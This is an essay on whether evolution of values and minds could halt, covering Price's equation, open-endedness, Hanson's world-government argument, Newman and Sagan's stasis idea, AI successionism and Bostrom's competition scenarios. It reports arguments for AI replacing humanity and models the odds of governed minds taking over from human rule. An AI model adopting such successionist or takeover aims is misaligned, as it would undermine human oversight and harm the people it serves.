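# Whether the open-ended evolution of values and intelligence could come to a halt

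## What it would mean for evolution to stop

Evolution is change in the make-up of a population over generations. Much of it happens through natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed in 1858. Individuals differ and offspring tend to resemble their parents, so traits that help individuals survive and reproduce spread. Over billions of years this process produced every living species, as well as human minds and the attachments, rivalries and moral feelings from which human values grew. Nobody planned those values, and there is no obvious reason to think they are final, so philosophers and AI researchers ask whether the process that made them will continue and whether it should.

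Suppose that in a million years people with much the same genes and brains as ours still govern everything humanity has reached. They have never altered their own biology, merged with machines or copied their minds into computers. They may own machines far more capable than themselves, but the machines serve human ends. Has evolution ended? A microbiologist would say no, since bacteria are still adapting. A historian would want to know whether laws and religions still change. Someone who thinks of evolution as whatever led from single cells to minds might say that it ended long ago. These people do not really disagree, because they mean different things by "evolution", and answering the question mostly requires distinguishing those meanings.

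### When natural selection happens

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in 1970 and reworded them in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes both versions. In the 1978 version, members of a species differ in body and behaviour (variation), offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Darwin's example was a wolf with long legs, which catches more prey, avoids starvation and leaves long-legged pups.

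The conditions for evolution are less strict than they seem. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that inheritance does not require faithful copying, only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. Variation need not be random either, and biology attaches no theoretical importance to the line between natural and artificial selection, so a dog breeder's choices count as selection.

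The conditions also don't mention DNA, so culture can meet them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of alchemy. Alchemists taught their ideas to pupils, who kept some and dropped others, until chemistry, which descended from alchemy, replaced it. The "parents" here are teachers and books. Philosophers still dispute whether evolutionary theory explains the spread of ideas or only redescribes it, but ideas clearly vary, are inherited, and spread unequally.

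Designed minds can meet the conditions too. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and adapt one another's, and traced which models came from which. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct offspring had any offspring of their own, so models differed sharply in how much they reproduced. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did. Unusually by biological standards, two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, because developers make many changes at once and in the same direction. The "genes" in this study were mostly descriptive labels such as licence, language and task, so it demonstrates lineages with heritable traits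 but provides little evidence about anything like values.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, comes closer. Agents built on one of three language models played a repeated game in which cooperation helps the group but selfishness benefits the individual, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. Populations built on Claude kept cooperating at around 80 to 90 percent. Those built on GPT-4 started near 70 percent and declined, while those built on Gemini were often below 60 percent. These are 2024 models in a toy setting, but selection did at least act on a disposition towards others. People still decide which real AI systems get computing power and hence which lineages grow, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) stresses. On Godfrey-Smith's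 account, this makes people the breeders of systems that are still under selection.

### Selection and transmission

A population can satisfy all three conditions and still not change. An equation named after the geneticist George Price shows how. In words, mean fitness times the change in the average trait equals a term for selection plus a term for change in transmission. In symbols:

W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

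Here z is an individual's trait, such as height, or 1 for someone who holds a certain value and 0 for someone who does not. An individual's fitness w is the number of offspring it leaves. W and Z are the population averages of w and z, and ΔZ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E(w Δz) is the population average of that difference, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. No term in the equation is specific to genetics, which is why Hendrycks and others apply it to ideas and machines.

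In a simplified example, half of a population believes in a duty of hospitality to strangers, and each child has one parent. Believers leave 1.1 children on average and everyone else leaves 0.9, so mean fitness is 1. If every child keeps the parent's view, the selection term is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, the transmission term is zero, and the share of believers rises from 50 to 55 percent. If 10 percent of believers' children instead give up the belief, the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = −0.055. Selection still favours the belief as strongly as before, but the two terms now add up to −0.005, so the share falls from 50 to 49.5 percent.

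If the same rates hold in every generation, the group's share falls towards 45 percent and levels off there, because the gain from larger families and the loss from defecting children then cancel. An observer would see no change, even though selection continues. If no child ever defects, the share passes 99 percent after 23 generations, and selection then has almost no variation left to act on.

The calculation counted children as descendants, a choice that matters a good deal for arguments about culture. Suppose instead that a person's descendants are the people who end up with that person's view, and that the defecting children took their view from non-believers. Believers then have 0.99 descendants each and non-believers 1.01. The believers' share still falls to 49.5 percent, but the transmission term is zero and the whole fall comes from selection, which now acts against hospitality.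 We therefore cannot say whether selection still acts on values without first defining what counts as a descendant.

Populations also change by chance. Genetic drift occurs when a trait becomes more or less common because of which individuals happened to reproduce, and every real population undergoes some. Writers on the long-term future similarly use "value drift" to mean a change in values that nobody chose and that selection for success doesn't explain. The change in the example was drift if the children simply lost interest in hospitality, but closer to selection if a more attractive creed won them over.

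### Evolution that keeps producing new things

So far the trait has only become more or less common, and nothing new has appeared. Many people who worry about evolution stopping have the end of novelty in mind. Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving systems in software and chemistry, have thought hardest about this problem, and they have long been frustrated by how soon most of their systems stop producing anything new. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016), a report on a 2015 workshop, loosely defines an open-ended system as one that can keep producing novel organisms instead of settling into a near-stable state after which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Applied to minds and values, open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of agents, abilities or values without reaching a final state.

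The workshop's participants concluded that there are several kinds of open-endedness, and that people should say which they mean. A system might keep generating new adaptations, new kinds of entity, or more complex ones, or it might keep getting better at evolving. Some kinds are trivial to achieve. For example, a program that rewards longer strings of digits will produce longer strings indefinitely. The major transitions, in which separate reproducers such as single cells join into a larger whole that reproduces as a unit, are among the most demanding. Taylor and colleagues also prefer "ongoing" novelty to "perpetual" novelty, since no finite period of observation can establish that a process has no ceiling. They cite a long-running laboratory experiment on *E. coli* in which the bacteria's gains in fitness best fit a curve with no upper bound, which is suggestive but doesn't rule out a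 ceiling.

Two of the speakers, Guillaume Beslon and David Ackley, doubted that major transitions could go on forever in a finite world, because each transition makes individuals larger and fewer. Ackley extrapolated the series to a population of one that never dies. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at its highest level. It suggests that evolution might stop through its own transitions, without anyone deciding that it should.

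*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness more precisely. A system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict the series of artifacts it produces, which could be organisms, aircraft designs or moral outlooks. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing everything up to time t is ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is some still later T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

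Television static is learnable but not novel, because once the observer has grasped that it is uniform noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels keeps producing novelty but isn't learnable. Other systems are both novel and learnable, and so open-ended, but only for a while. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion variants, kept surprising its observers for about a month of training. The novelty then levelled off because the tasks and the agent's network were both too limited to supply more. Hughes and colleagues call this finite open-endedness.

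Their definition depends on the observer, which matters for the million-year case. They imagine a person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles, who stops learning once their memory is full and they begin to forget earlier articles. People with unaltered brains have a similar limit, even if writing and institutions extend it a great deal. Past that limit, a stream of new values or discoveries would no longer be open-ended *for them*, though it might be for some other mind.

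### Three ways to come to a halt

For evolution to stop could mean that selection ends, that novelty ends, or that the dominant values become fixed. People often confuse these, but any one can happen without the other two.

First, selection could stop while values go on changing and multiplying. If everyone leaves the same number of descendants whatever they believe, the selection term is zero. But with the same 10 percent of children defecting, hospitality still falls from 50 to 45 percent in one generation, and some of those children may take up a morality that no one has held before.

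Novelty can run out while selection continues. For example, a few old moral outlooks might replace one another in a cycle, each doing well until it is common and its rival can exploit it. Selection would be strong and no outlook would ever be secure, but nothing new would appear. Selection can also be stabilising, removing departures from the existing type and so keeping a population as it is. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of short, medium and tall individuals in which the medium ones have the most offspring, a few of whom turn out short or tall, and each generation looks just like the last. The covariance between height and fitness is zero because fitness neither rises nor falls with height overall, so a zero in Price's selection term does not prove that selection has stopped. A society in which heresies kept arising and dying out would also look unchanging from outside.

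Fixed values are a different case. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines lock-in as a state in which the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Hospitality at 45 percent is stable but not locked in, because a change in birth rates would shift it. Lock-in is also stronger than path dependence, in which early events leave a lasting mark on later ones but a great deal may still change. It concerns only the values that determine the long-term future. Under a constitution that no one could ever amend, bacteria would still adapt, firms would still compete, and people might invent thousands of moralities, though none of these would ever govern.

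The million-year case specifies only who rules. It excludes a new kind of agent taking over, which would end novelty in one area, though arguably the most important one. Rulers and subjects could still differ in how many children they have, and their values could still change. A million years is about 40,000 human generations, which is enough time for a very large number of moral revolutions.

Views fall into roughly three camps. Some think that lasting human rule would end open-ended evolution and that this would be an enormous loss. Others think that evolution left to itself could just as easily destroy what people care about, and that it must be brought under control before it does. A third group doubts that anyone will get to choose, because they expect competition to keep shaping values whatever people want. Much of the disagreement is factual: whether unmodified humans are still evolving,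 how far their ancestors' survival problems still shape their psychology, whether culture still selects values, whether any institution or machine could hold values fixed for long, and whether designed minds would evolve by natural selection once people stopped choosing among them. The rest is about how much of worth would be lost, and how much protected, by locking in present values.

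## The case that lasting human rule would end evolution, and that this would be a loss

The economist Robin Hanson has long worried that humanity will one day govern itself so thoroughly that nothing new can replace it. *To Beat Aliens, We Must Become Aliens*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives the core of his argument. Our ancestors were animals, then primates, foragers, farmers and industrialists. Each age changed how they lived and thought and what they valued, and took them further from the world in which human nature formed. Hanson expects our descendants to need several more such ages before they can spread through the universe. One might be an "age of em", dominated by uploads, which are human minds run as software.

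People tend to see such changes as losses when they anticipate them. Our descendants might alter human nature to feel at home in their new world, but that prospect could itself horrify us. People in earlier ages could do little to prevent changes that horrified them because nobody governed enough of the world, but a world government could stop such changes. Hanson therefore expects that some age, which exists only because many earlier ones gave way, will "stand athwart history, yelling 'Stop!'"

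Hanson would like each age to "diminish, and go into the West," in Tolkien's phrase, but past ages did not give way so graciously. Foragers did not step aside for farmers. Farming spread over thousands of years while foragers went on living elsewhere, and a few still do, just as other primates still live alongside us. A new way of life could spread as long as its predecessors could not stop it everywhere at once. Worldwide coordination is therefore the crucial step in Hanson's argument. Farming could start in a single valley where people were willing to try it, but under a world government they would have needed permission.

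People who could prevent the next era may not want to. Hanson ran four Twitter polls asking whether those living in various eras would, by their own values, have wanted to prevent the next one. By about two to one, respondents thought foragers would have prevented farming, which brought hard work, war, inequality and slavery to people used to leisure and equality. By a similar margin, they thought religious, nationalistic farmers would have prevented industry. But majorities thought primates would not have prevented humans, and people of the industrial era would not prevent an age of em.

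These polls are very weak evidence. Hanson gives no sample sizes, and the respondents were industrial-era people who happened to see his posts and were guessing at the values of apes and long-dead humans. Even if respondents voted two to one that foragers would have objected, that doesn't mean there is a two-in-three chance they would have. In the one poll about living people, respondents gave the reassuring answer, but they were probably unusually used to thinking about ems.

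Hanson still calls the results bad news for the chance of many future ages, and arithmetic supports him better than the polls do. If every age has an even chance of blocking the next, the chance of getting through five more is 1 in 32. Even if the risk is only 10 percent per age, the chance of getting through twenty is about 12 percent. But these figures hold only if every block is permanent. A ban that lapses after three centuries only delays the next age, so the chances depend heavily on how long a world government could last.

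### Governments that decay and governments that last

Hanson has given two answers. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, also on Overcoming Bias, he argues that competition between organisms, cultures, firms and empires explains most of history's large trends, and that hopeful people underrate it when they imagine a planned future. He traces their hope to our forager past, when small bands made decisions by consensus. He thinks the main obstacle to large-scale collective design is "rot", the decay of complex institutions over time, which those bands were too small to discover.

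Hanson thinks a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably forbid people to settle other stars, because independent colonies would bring competition back. The astronomer Frank Drake, who worked on the search for alien life, listed a similar fear among the possible reasons why no aliens have settled Earth, because a civilization might refuse to support colonies that could later attack it. But Hanson also expects the government to decay slowly and eventually cause civilization to collapse with it. In that case human rule would block evolution only until it collapsed, which is bad but isn't a permanent halt.

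Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter* is gloomier. The title refers to the "great filter", Hanson's term for everything that keeps dead matter from becoming a civilization visible from far away. He considers four possible outcomes for Earth. Free expeditions might reach other stars and found a galaxy of varied cultures, where cultural evolution could flourish again. A catastrophe might prevent any new civilization from arising in the half billion years that Earth can still support advanced life. Expeditions might leave but be too tightly controlled to ever become rivals, though Hanson thinks such control is too hard to be likely. Or an entrenched and effectively immortal world government might keep everyone at home. He considers this last outcome the largest part of the filter still ahead of us. Once there were no more technologies to invent, such a government wouldn't need to be creative,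 because it would only have to maintain its abilities and its control of Earth.

Readers commenting on Overcoming Bias noticed that Hanson thinks cultures without rivals decay, yet expects a world government, which would have no rivals, to last hundreds of millions of years. One reader pointed out that Ancient Egypt, by that reader's count the longest-lived civilization, lasted three or four thousand years. Someone, apparently Hanson, agreed in a short reply that culture probably decays without competition, but added that a stable, restrictive government might appear only after many civilizations had risen and fallen.

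This answer is stronger than it looks because it doesn't depend on the typical government lasting. Suppose that in each cycle of civilization there is a probability p that a permanent government forms and a probability q that free colonists get away. Otherwise the civilization falls and the cycle starts again. Given enough cycles, one of these two irreversible outcomes will happen. The probability that the permanent government comes first is p/(p + q). If p is 1 percent and q is 3 percent, evolution halts one time in four, even though 96 percent of cycles end in collapse.

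So the decay of governments does not refute Hanson. But the halt is more likely than free settlement only if p is larger than q, and he estimates neither. He instead points out that states have become more capable and more centralised, and that the world's cultures are merging. These trends are reasons to expect a world government, but they are much weaker evidence that one could be permanent, and p may be zero.

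Better government might raise it. Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which voters choose the goals and betting markets determine which policies are expected to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he admits he missed the most worrying use of his idea. He had thought existing forms of government too incompetent to run a whole world for long. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be good at both. It could prevent rivals from arising while cultural drift, or cultural change that competition doesn't correct, shrank humanity "comfortably toward extinction".

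### Caution among near-immortals

Hanson's future rulers choose to stop evolution, but the planetary scientists William Newman and Carl Sagan described how selection could stop it without anyone choosing to. In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), they tried to explain why aliens haven't colonised Earth. Most of the report is a mathematical model of how slowly settlement would spread, but they also suggested a social reason.

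Newman and Sagan supposed that an advanced society might abolish disease and ageing, so that people died only in accidents or geological and stellar disasters. With so few deaths, it would have to restrict births strictly. Travelling between stars is presumably more dangerous than staying at home. If people partly inherit their attitude to such risks, natural selection would gradually remove everyone "without a deep passion for the longest possible lifespans". The survivors would have "a profound commitment to stasis" and no wish to colonise anything. They also wondered whether our own interest in colonising space is partly a quest for immortality, which people who were already immortal would not need.

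To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose people who stay at home have a 1 in a million chance of dying each year, while explorers have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Both have children at the same rate, and the children take after their parents. After 100,000 years, the ratio of explorers to people who stay at home would have fallen by a factor of about 20,000. In a society with many births, differences in family size could easily outweigh such a small difference in accidental deaths, but among people who hardly ever have children, selection acts mostly through deaths.

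As Newman and Sagan state, the argument assumes that the cautious and the adventurous reproduce equally. In the example, one extra child every 10,000 years or so would cancel the explorers' disadvantage. An explorer who reaches an empty planet might have many more than that, since there is room for them, while people on a full planet must limit their families. Newman and Sagan's own model implies this difference, because its settled worlds fill up and stop growing, and only frontier worlds send out new colonists. Selection could therefore make the home world ever more cautious while favouring adventurous people at the frontier. Stasis would be general only if nobody left before the cautious took over, or if settlers limited births as strictly as people at home. In the model, limiting births greatly slows the spread of settlement. Colonists from the nearest civilization would take about 30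 million years to reach Earth if their population grew slowly, but about 13 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, if it did not grow at all.

J. N. Nielsen (2017), in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, gives a reason to think that some people would get away. People differ in their tolerance for risk, and if only 1 percent of seven billion people wanted to explore, there would be seventy million explorers. Selection might eventually eliminate that 1 percent, but a civilization would probably be able to build starships long before then. Nielsen also doubts that a civilization with very advanced science could stay stagnant while it kept learning new things, even if it never left home.

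This is still the clearest case of selection halting itself, because it would use up the variation it acts on. But the argument fits unmodified humans rather badly. People who never altered their biology would presumably still age and die, and their children might be bolder than they were. Near-immortals are more likely to be people who have modified themselves, so modification could end in stasis this way too. Newman and Sagan did not put much weight on the argument. They called it impossible to reliably predict the social behaviour of an advanced civilization, and offered the argument as one example of what might hold such a civilization back.

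### Forbidding, outnumbering or governing other minds

Hanson's argument is about people in one age forbidding the next. In principle, unmodified humans could stay in charge for a million years without forbidding other minds. How much evolution they stopped would depend on what they did instead.

If humans banned uploads, enhanced people and independent AIs, and enforced the ban everywhere, no new kind of mind could appear by those routes. Moralities and institutions might still change a great deal, but Hanson's prediction would be largely right.

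Humans would do little to stop evolution merely by outnumbering other minds. Ten billion humans could share the world with a million minds of other kinds, which would go on evolving. Being more numerous also wouldn't necessarily put humans in charge, since bacteria far outnumber humans but don't rule them.

The difficult case is one in which humans govern but let other minds exist, vary and reproduce under human law, much as farmers do with livestock. New abilities, arts and moralities could all appear. Humans would only have to refuse to let any of these minds take over. Lasting human rule would then end the succession of ages that Hanson describes without ending open-ended evolution in general.

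I think Hanson's best reply would be that this arrangement is unlikely to last.

Suppose the minds under human government have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of taking over. Human rule then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 1.4 million. Rulers who wanted to last would therefore have strong reasons to keep other minds weak, few, or close to familiar types. They would be especially wary of colonies, since a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive. Less cautious rulers would mostly lose power long before the million years were up.

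This reply assumes that capable minds would be rivals. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, who thinks AI could remain just a tool that helps humans flourish. If AI systems reliably had no wish to rule, the yearly risk might be tiny no matter how capable they became. Their abilities could then keep growing under human rule, but their values could not evolve freely, because they would always have to defer to humans.

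### The successionists

Carson was speaking at an invitation-only symposium that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was how to create a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Faggella told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Vox reported the following May that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Their presence shows that the idea has an audience in influential places, but not that all the guests agreed with it or how many of their colleagues do.

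At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He argued that humanity carries it now but may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further, and have experiences and kinds of moral value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should let it. He mocked the alternative as tying our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

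Faggella's written definition has a different emphasis. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him describing an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities, which is far from obvious. A machine could be extremely capable and hard to destroy without being conscious, and on the torch argument it would then carry nothing of value. Faggella does not welcome every possible replacement. His conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, published as *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), covers whether an AI's sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid.

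Any such criteria would be hard to apply. Faggella interviews guests about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. In one episode, *The Next Phase of Evolution Is Artificial*, he and the computer scientist Lee Spector discuss why people today may struggle to understand later minds. If so, people may be unable to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one before handing over control.

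Another guest on the series was Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. The title of his episode, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is a fair summary of his attitude. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
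2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks human rule will end because nobody can coordinate the world, and he concludes that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will succeed us. Hanson fears that global coordination will emerge, and expects it to. Both assume that humans could hold on to power only by acting together on a global scale.

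Sutton also thinks we should welcome succession. He places it among the universe's great transitions, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. Humans and other animals replicate without understanding how they work, but designed minds could understand themselves and so change themselves much faster. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls for people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* This objection to human rule concerns what we might owe such minds once they exist, and it would apply even if human rule did nothing to slow evolution.

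When Patel objected that we would not happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were human, Sutton replied that much depends on how people feel about change. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change to expect. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to control it, and said that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This concession is important because, if billions of people decline to be succeeded, it is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable.

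### Whether a halt would be bad

The prediction that lasting human rule would stop evolution is independent of the judgement that this would be a loss. Several Overcoming Bias commenters granted much of Hanson's prediction but did not share his regret. One argued that a civilization that stays at home might still achieve enormous welfare, while one that fills the galaxy might become less free and less humane. On this view, continuous cultural evolution is worth having only if it helps people flourish. Another commenter replied that anything you want to last has to be part of something that can survive.

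Someone might also think the end of novelty would be a terrible loss and still expect human rulers to allow plenty of it. Others want humanity to give way, but not to AI. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI but want posthumans to take over from our species. By posthumans they mean transformed versions of themselves, perhaps merged with machines or uploaded. At the symposium, a Vox reporter also met people who wanted to merge with AI. A researcher there from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive at all, reasoning that AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

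Some people who expect human rule to end are unhappy about it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and sees no alternative to humanity being permanently ruled by a superintelligence. He told her that this was "not my preferred outcome", but better than everyone dying. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. They would consider a successor only if something like an incurable virus pushed us to the brink of extinction, as a way of handing down what we value.

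Perhaps the most persuasive argument that ending evolution would be a loss comes from Hanson, who asks whether pre-human primates should have wanted to prevent the rise of humans. Most of us are glad they didn't prevent it. A planet of apes would have lacked music, science and most of what we now think worth having. No ape could have known what it was missing, and we may be just as ignorant about what comes after us.

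But we are the successors, and successors will usually approve of themselves. Beings that filled the galaxy with something worthless, and were pleased with it, would also think that replacing us had been an improvement. Hanson's other examples make change look less beneficial. Foragers who foresaw slavery and endless farm labour would have had good reasons to object, and many generations of farmers lived with the results before industry made their descendants rich. The past suggests that people can fail to see what is valuable in their successors, but it doesn't guarantee that the next successors will be an improvement.

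Replacing humans would not necessarily keep evolution going either. Hanson expects the trend towards a restrictive world government to continue even if human-level AIs come to dominate society. Many futurists imagine a single AI with no rivals, for which competition and selection no longer matter, though Hanson is sceptical. Sutton suggests that future minds may not replicate, because AIs will design other AIs. Evolution could still continue, since designed lineages can vary and compete, but a single designer that chose every later mind could stop it. Faggella's written definition does not exclude such a designer. An AI could meet it by exceeding humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value, and then refuse to let anything succeed it.

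## The case for taking control of evolution

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that there are no good grounds for expecting later minds to be worth having, although people who would regret an end to evolution generally expect this. He thinks competition could keep producing ever more complex and intelligent beings while everything people care about slowly disappeared. He proposes choosing evolution's direction rather than stopping it.

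Step by step, the argument is as follows:

1. Evolution's past successes give us no good reason to think that it will keep leading somewhere good.
2. Future competition may favour agents that aren't conscious, or that never do anything for its own sake.
3. If it does and nobody intervenes, those agents will end up with almost all of the world's resources.
4. This would be a disaster even if other agents survived.
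5. People could avoid it only by preventing such agents from arising or by changing the conditions that make them successful.
6. Prevention would not be enough.
7. Only a singleton, with no rival power beside it, could change those conditions and keep them changed.

So if competition leads to this disaster by default, only a singleton can avert it. Bostrom sees no strong reason for or against assuming that competition does lead there, and he mainly wants to replace confidence in evolution with agnosticism.

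### Why past success is a poor guide

Life on Earth went from single cells to animals with minds, language and reason, and the last few centuries brought longer lives and far more knowledge. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian" for the view that this record gives us good grounds to expect this progress to continue, and he has two objections to that view.

One reason not to rely on evolution's past success is that it may have been luck. Life might die out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it emerges, before anyone there can wonder about its origins. Everyone who does wonder would then live on one of the remaining planets and find an unbroken history of success. They would find the same history if success were nearly certain everywhere, so they can't tell from it which is true.

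Bostrom later qualified this objection. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers could build it too, a question that runs into the same problem. The answer depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Under the "self-indication assumption", your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Suppose intelligence arises either on every planet with life or on one in a thousand, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. This rule then makes the first hypothesis a thousand times more likely than the second. Some people object to settling a biological question with so little biological evidence. Under the common alternatives, Shulman and Bostrom found that the evolutionary evidence rules out many specific ways intelligence could be extremely hard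 to evolve, but not the general possibility.

Geobiologists have also challenged one of the best-known arguments that human intelligence evolved by luck. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, he reasoned, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took far longer than a star lasts, the few planets that produced it in time would tend to do so late. He inferred that our evolution involved at least one extremely improbable step. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest instead that Earth's surface was unfit for complex cells, animals or people until late in its history. They offer this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

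Even if they are right, Bostrom's other objection, the one he relies on, still stands. A process that was almost certain to produce intelligent life could go wrong afterwards, because the conditions that favoured consciousness in animals might not favour it in software.

### The outsourcers and the drudges

In Bostrom's first scenario, some people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that rarely does accounts might rent arithmetic from a specialist firm, then language, and finally the capacity to make decisions about its own life. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so minds face pressure to standardise. Some uploads might prefer to do their own thinking, but they would be less efficient and would eventually be outcompeted.

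Human-like minds might eventually disappear, leaving only individual modules and vast colonies of them. Bostrom compares the colonies to corporations, which people usually value only for what they do for human beings, and the modules to pieces of code, which nobody thinks it wrong to delete. If neither the modules nor the colonies were conscious, a society of enormous wealth and intelligence would be, in a sense, "uninhabited". He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters just as much. He also doesn't think the scenario is inevitable. Bundles of modules about the size of a human mind might remain the most efficient, perhaps because a language module works well only with a decision module made to fit it. But the human design may be optimal only for brains made of neurons.

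The workers in his second scenario are conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People make friends, dance, play games and do philosophy because these inclinations served their ancestors well. In the future, the most successful way of life might be endless, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

*Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, quotes a reply from Robin Hanson. He compares people who reject their distant descendants to parents who disown a child, and advises them to learn what future minds would enjoy and take pride in before condemning them. This is a fair reply to the second scenario, since workers selected for hard work might love it, but not to the first, because unconscious modules have no pride or enjoyment to learn about. A commenter below the post, apparently Hanson, added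 that poor uploads need never feel pain, hunger or cold, and could live in luxurious surroundings. Another reader answered that they could have this luxury only if it didn't distract them from work.

### Why people can afford to be inefficient

The present looks very different from either scenario. Over the past two centuries people have become richer, and they spend much of their wealth on things that don't help them survive or reproduce. Bostrom thinks this is temporary because "human nature is in an evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning our inclinations fit past conditions better than present ones. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Hardly any men do this, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

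This matters economically because average income rises only when output grows faster than population. If output grows by 3 percent a year and population by 1 percent, average income doubles in about 35 years. If population instead grows by 5 percent, income halves in about 36 years. Population growth is held down at present because people don't want very many children and children take a long time to grow up. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that selection would eventually favour a stronger desire for children or a dislike of birth control. Incomes would then fall back towards subsistence, as the economist Thomas Malthus predicted around 1800.

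Uploading would remove both brakes. A copy is an adult from the moment it exists, and an upload that wanted a million copies could make them as fast as it could pay for the computers. If uploads doubled in number every month while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about one two-thousandth of its starting level after a year. Settling space wouldn't help for long. Bostrom notes that even if settlement spread at the speed of light, the rate at which it brought in new resources would grow only with the square of time, which unlimited copying would soon outpace.

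In Bostrom's view, wealth protects much of what people value from competition, and that wealth depends on people not reproducing as fast as they could. Someone with a comfortable income can spend a tenth of it on poetry, but if an upload that earns just enough to pay for its own computing did the same, it would be replaced by one that spends less on poetry.

The collapse in average income need not hit everyone equally. *Superintelligence 18* says biological humans would probably do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it safe from theft, and didn't multiply too quickly. That would protect the owners and their pastimes, but the rest of the population would be just as driven.

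### Whether the things people value are a handicap

Disequilibrium can't explain all of our apparently useless behaviour, since people in the Stone Age also danced and joked. Evolutionary theorists often explain such behaviour as a signal of qualities that are hard to observe directly. The standard example is the peacock's tail. Only a healthy male can sustain a large one, so peahens prefer males with one. Perhaps future minds would also have to be witty or musical to prove their worth.

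Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt it. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, better forms of proof may become available. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, many displays have little value in themselves. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth when their chiefs competed for status, and young men join gang fights partly to look tough.

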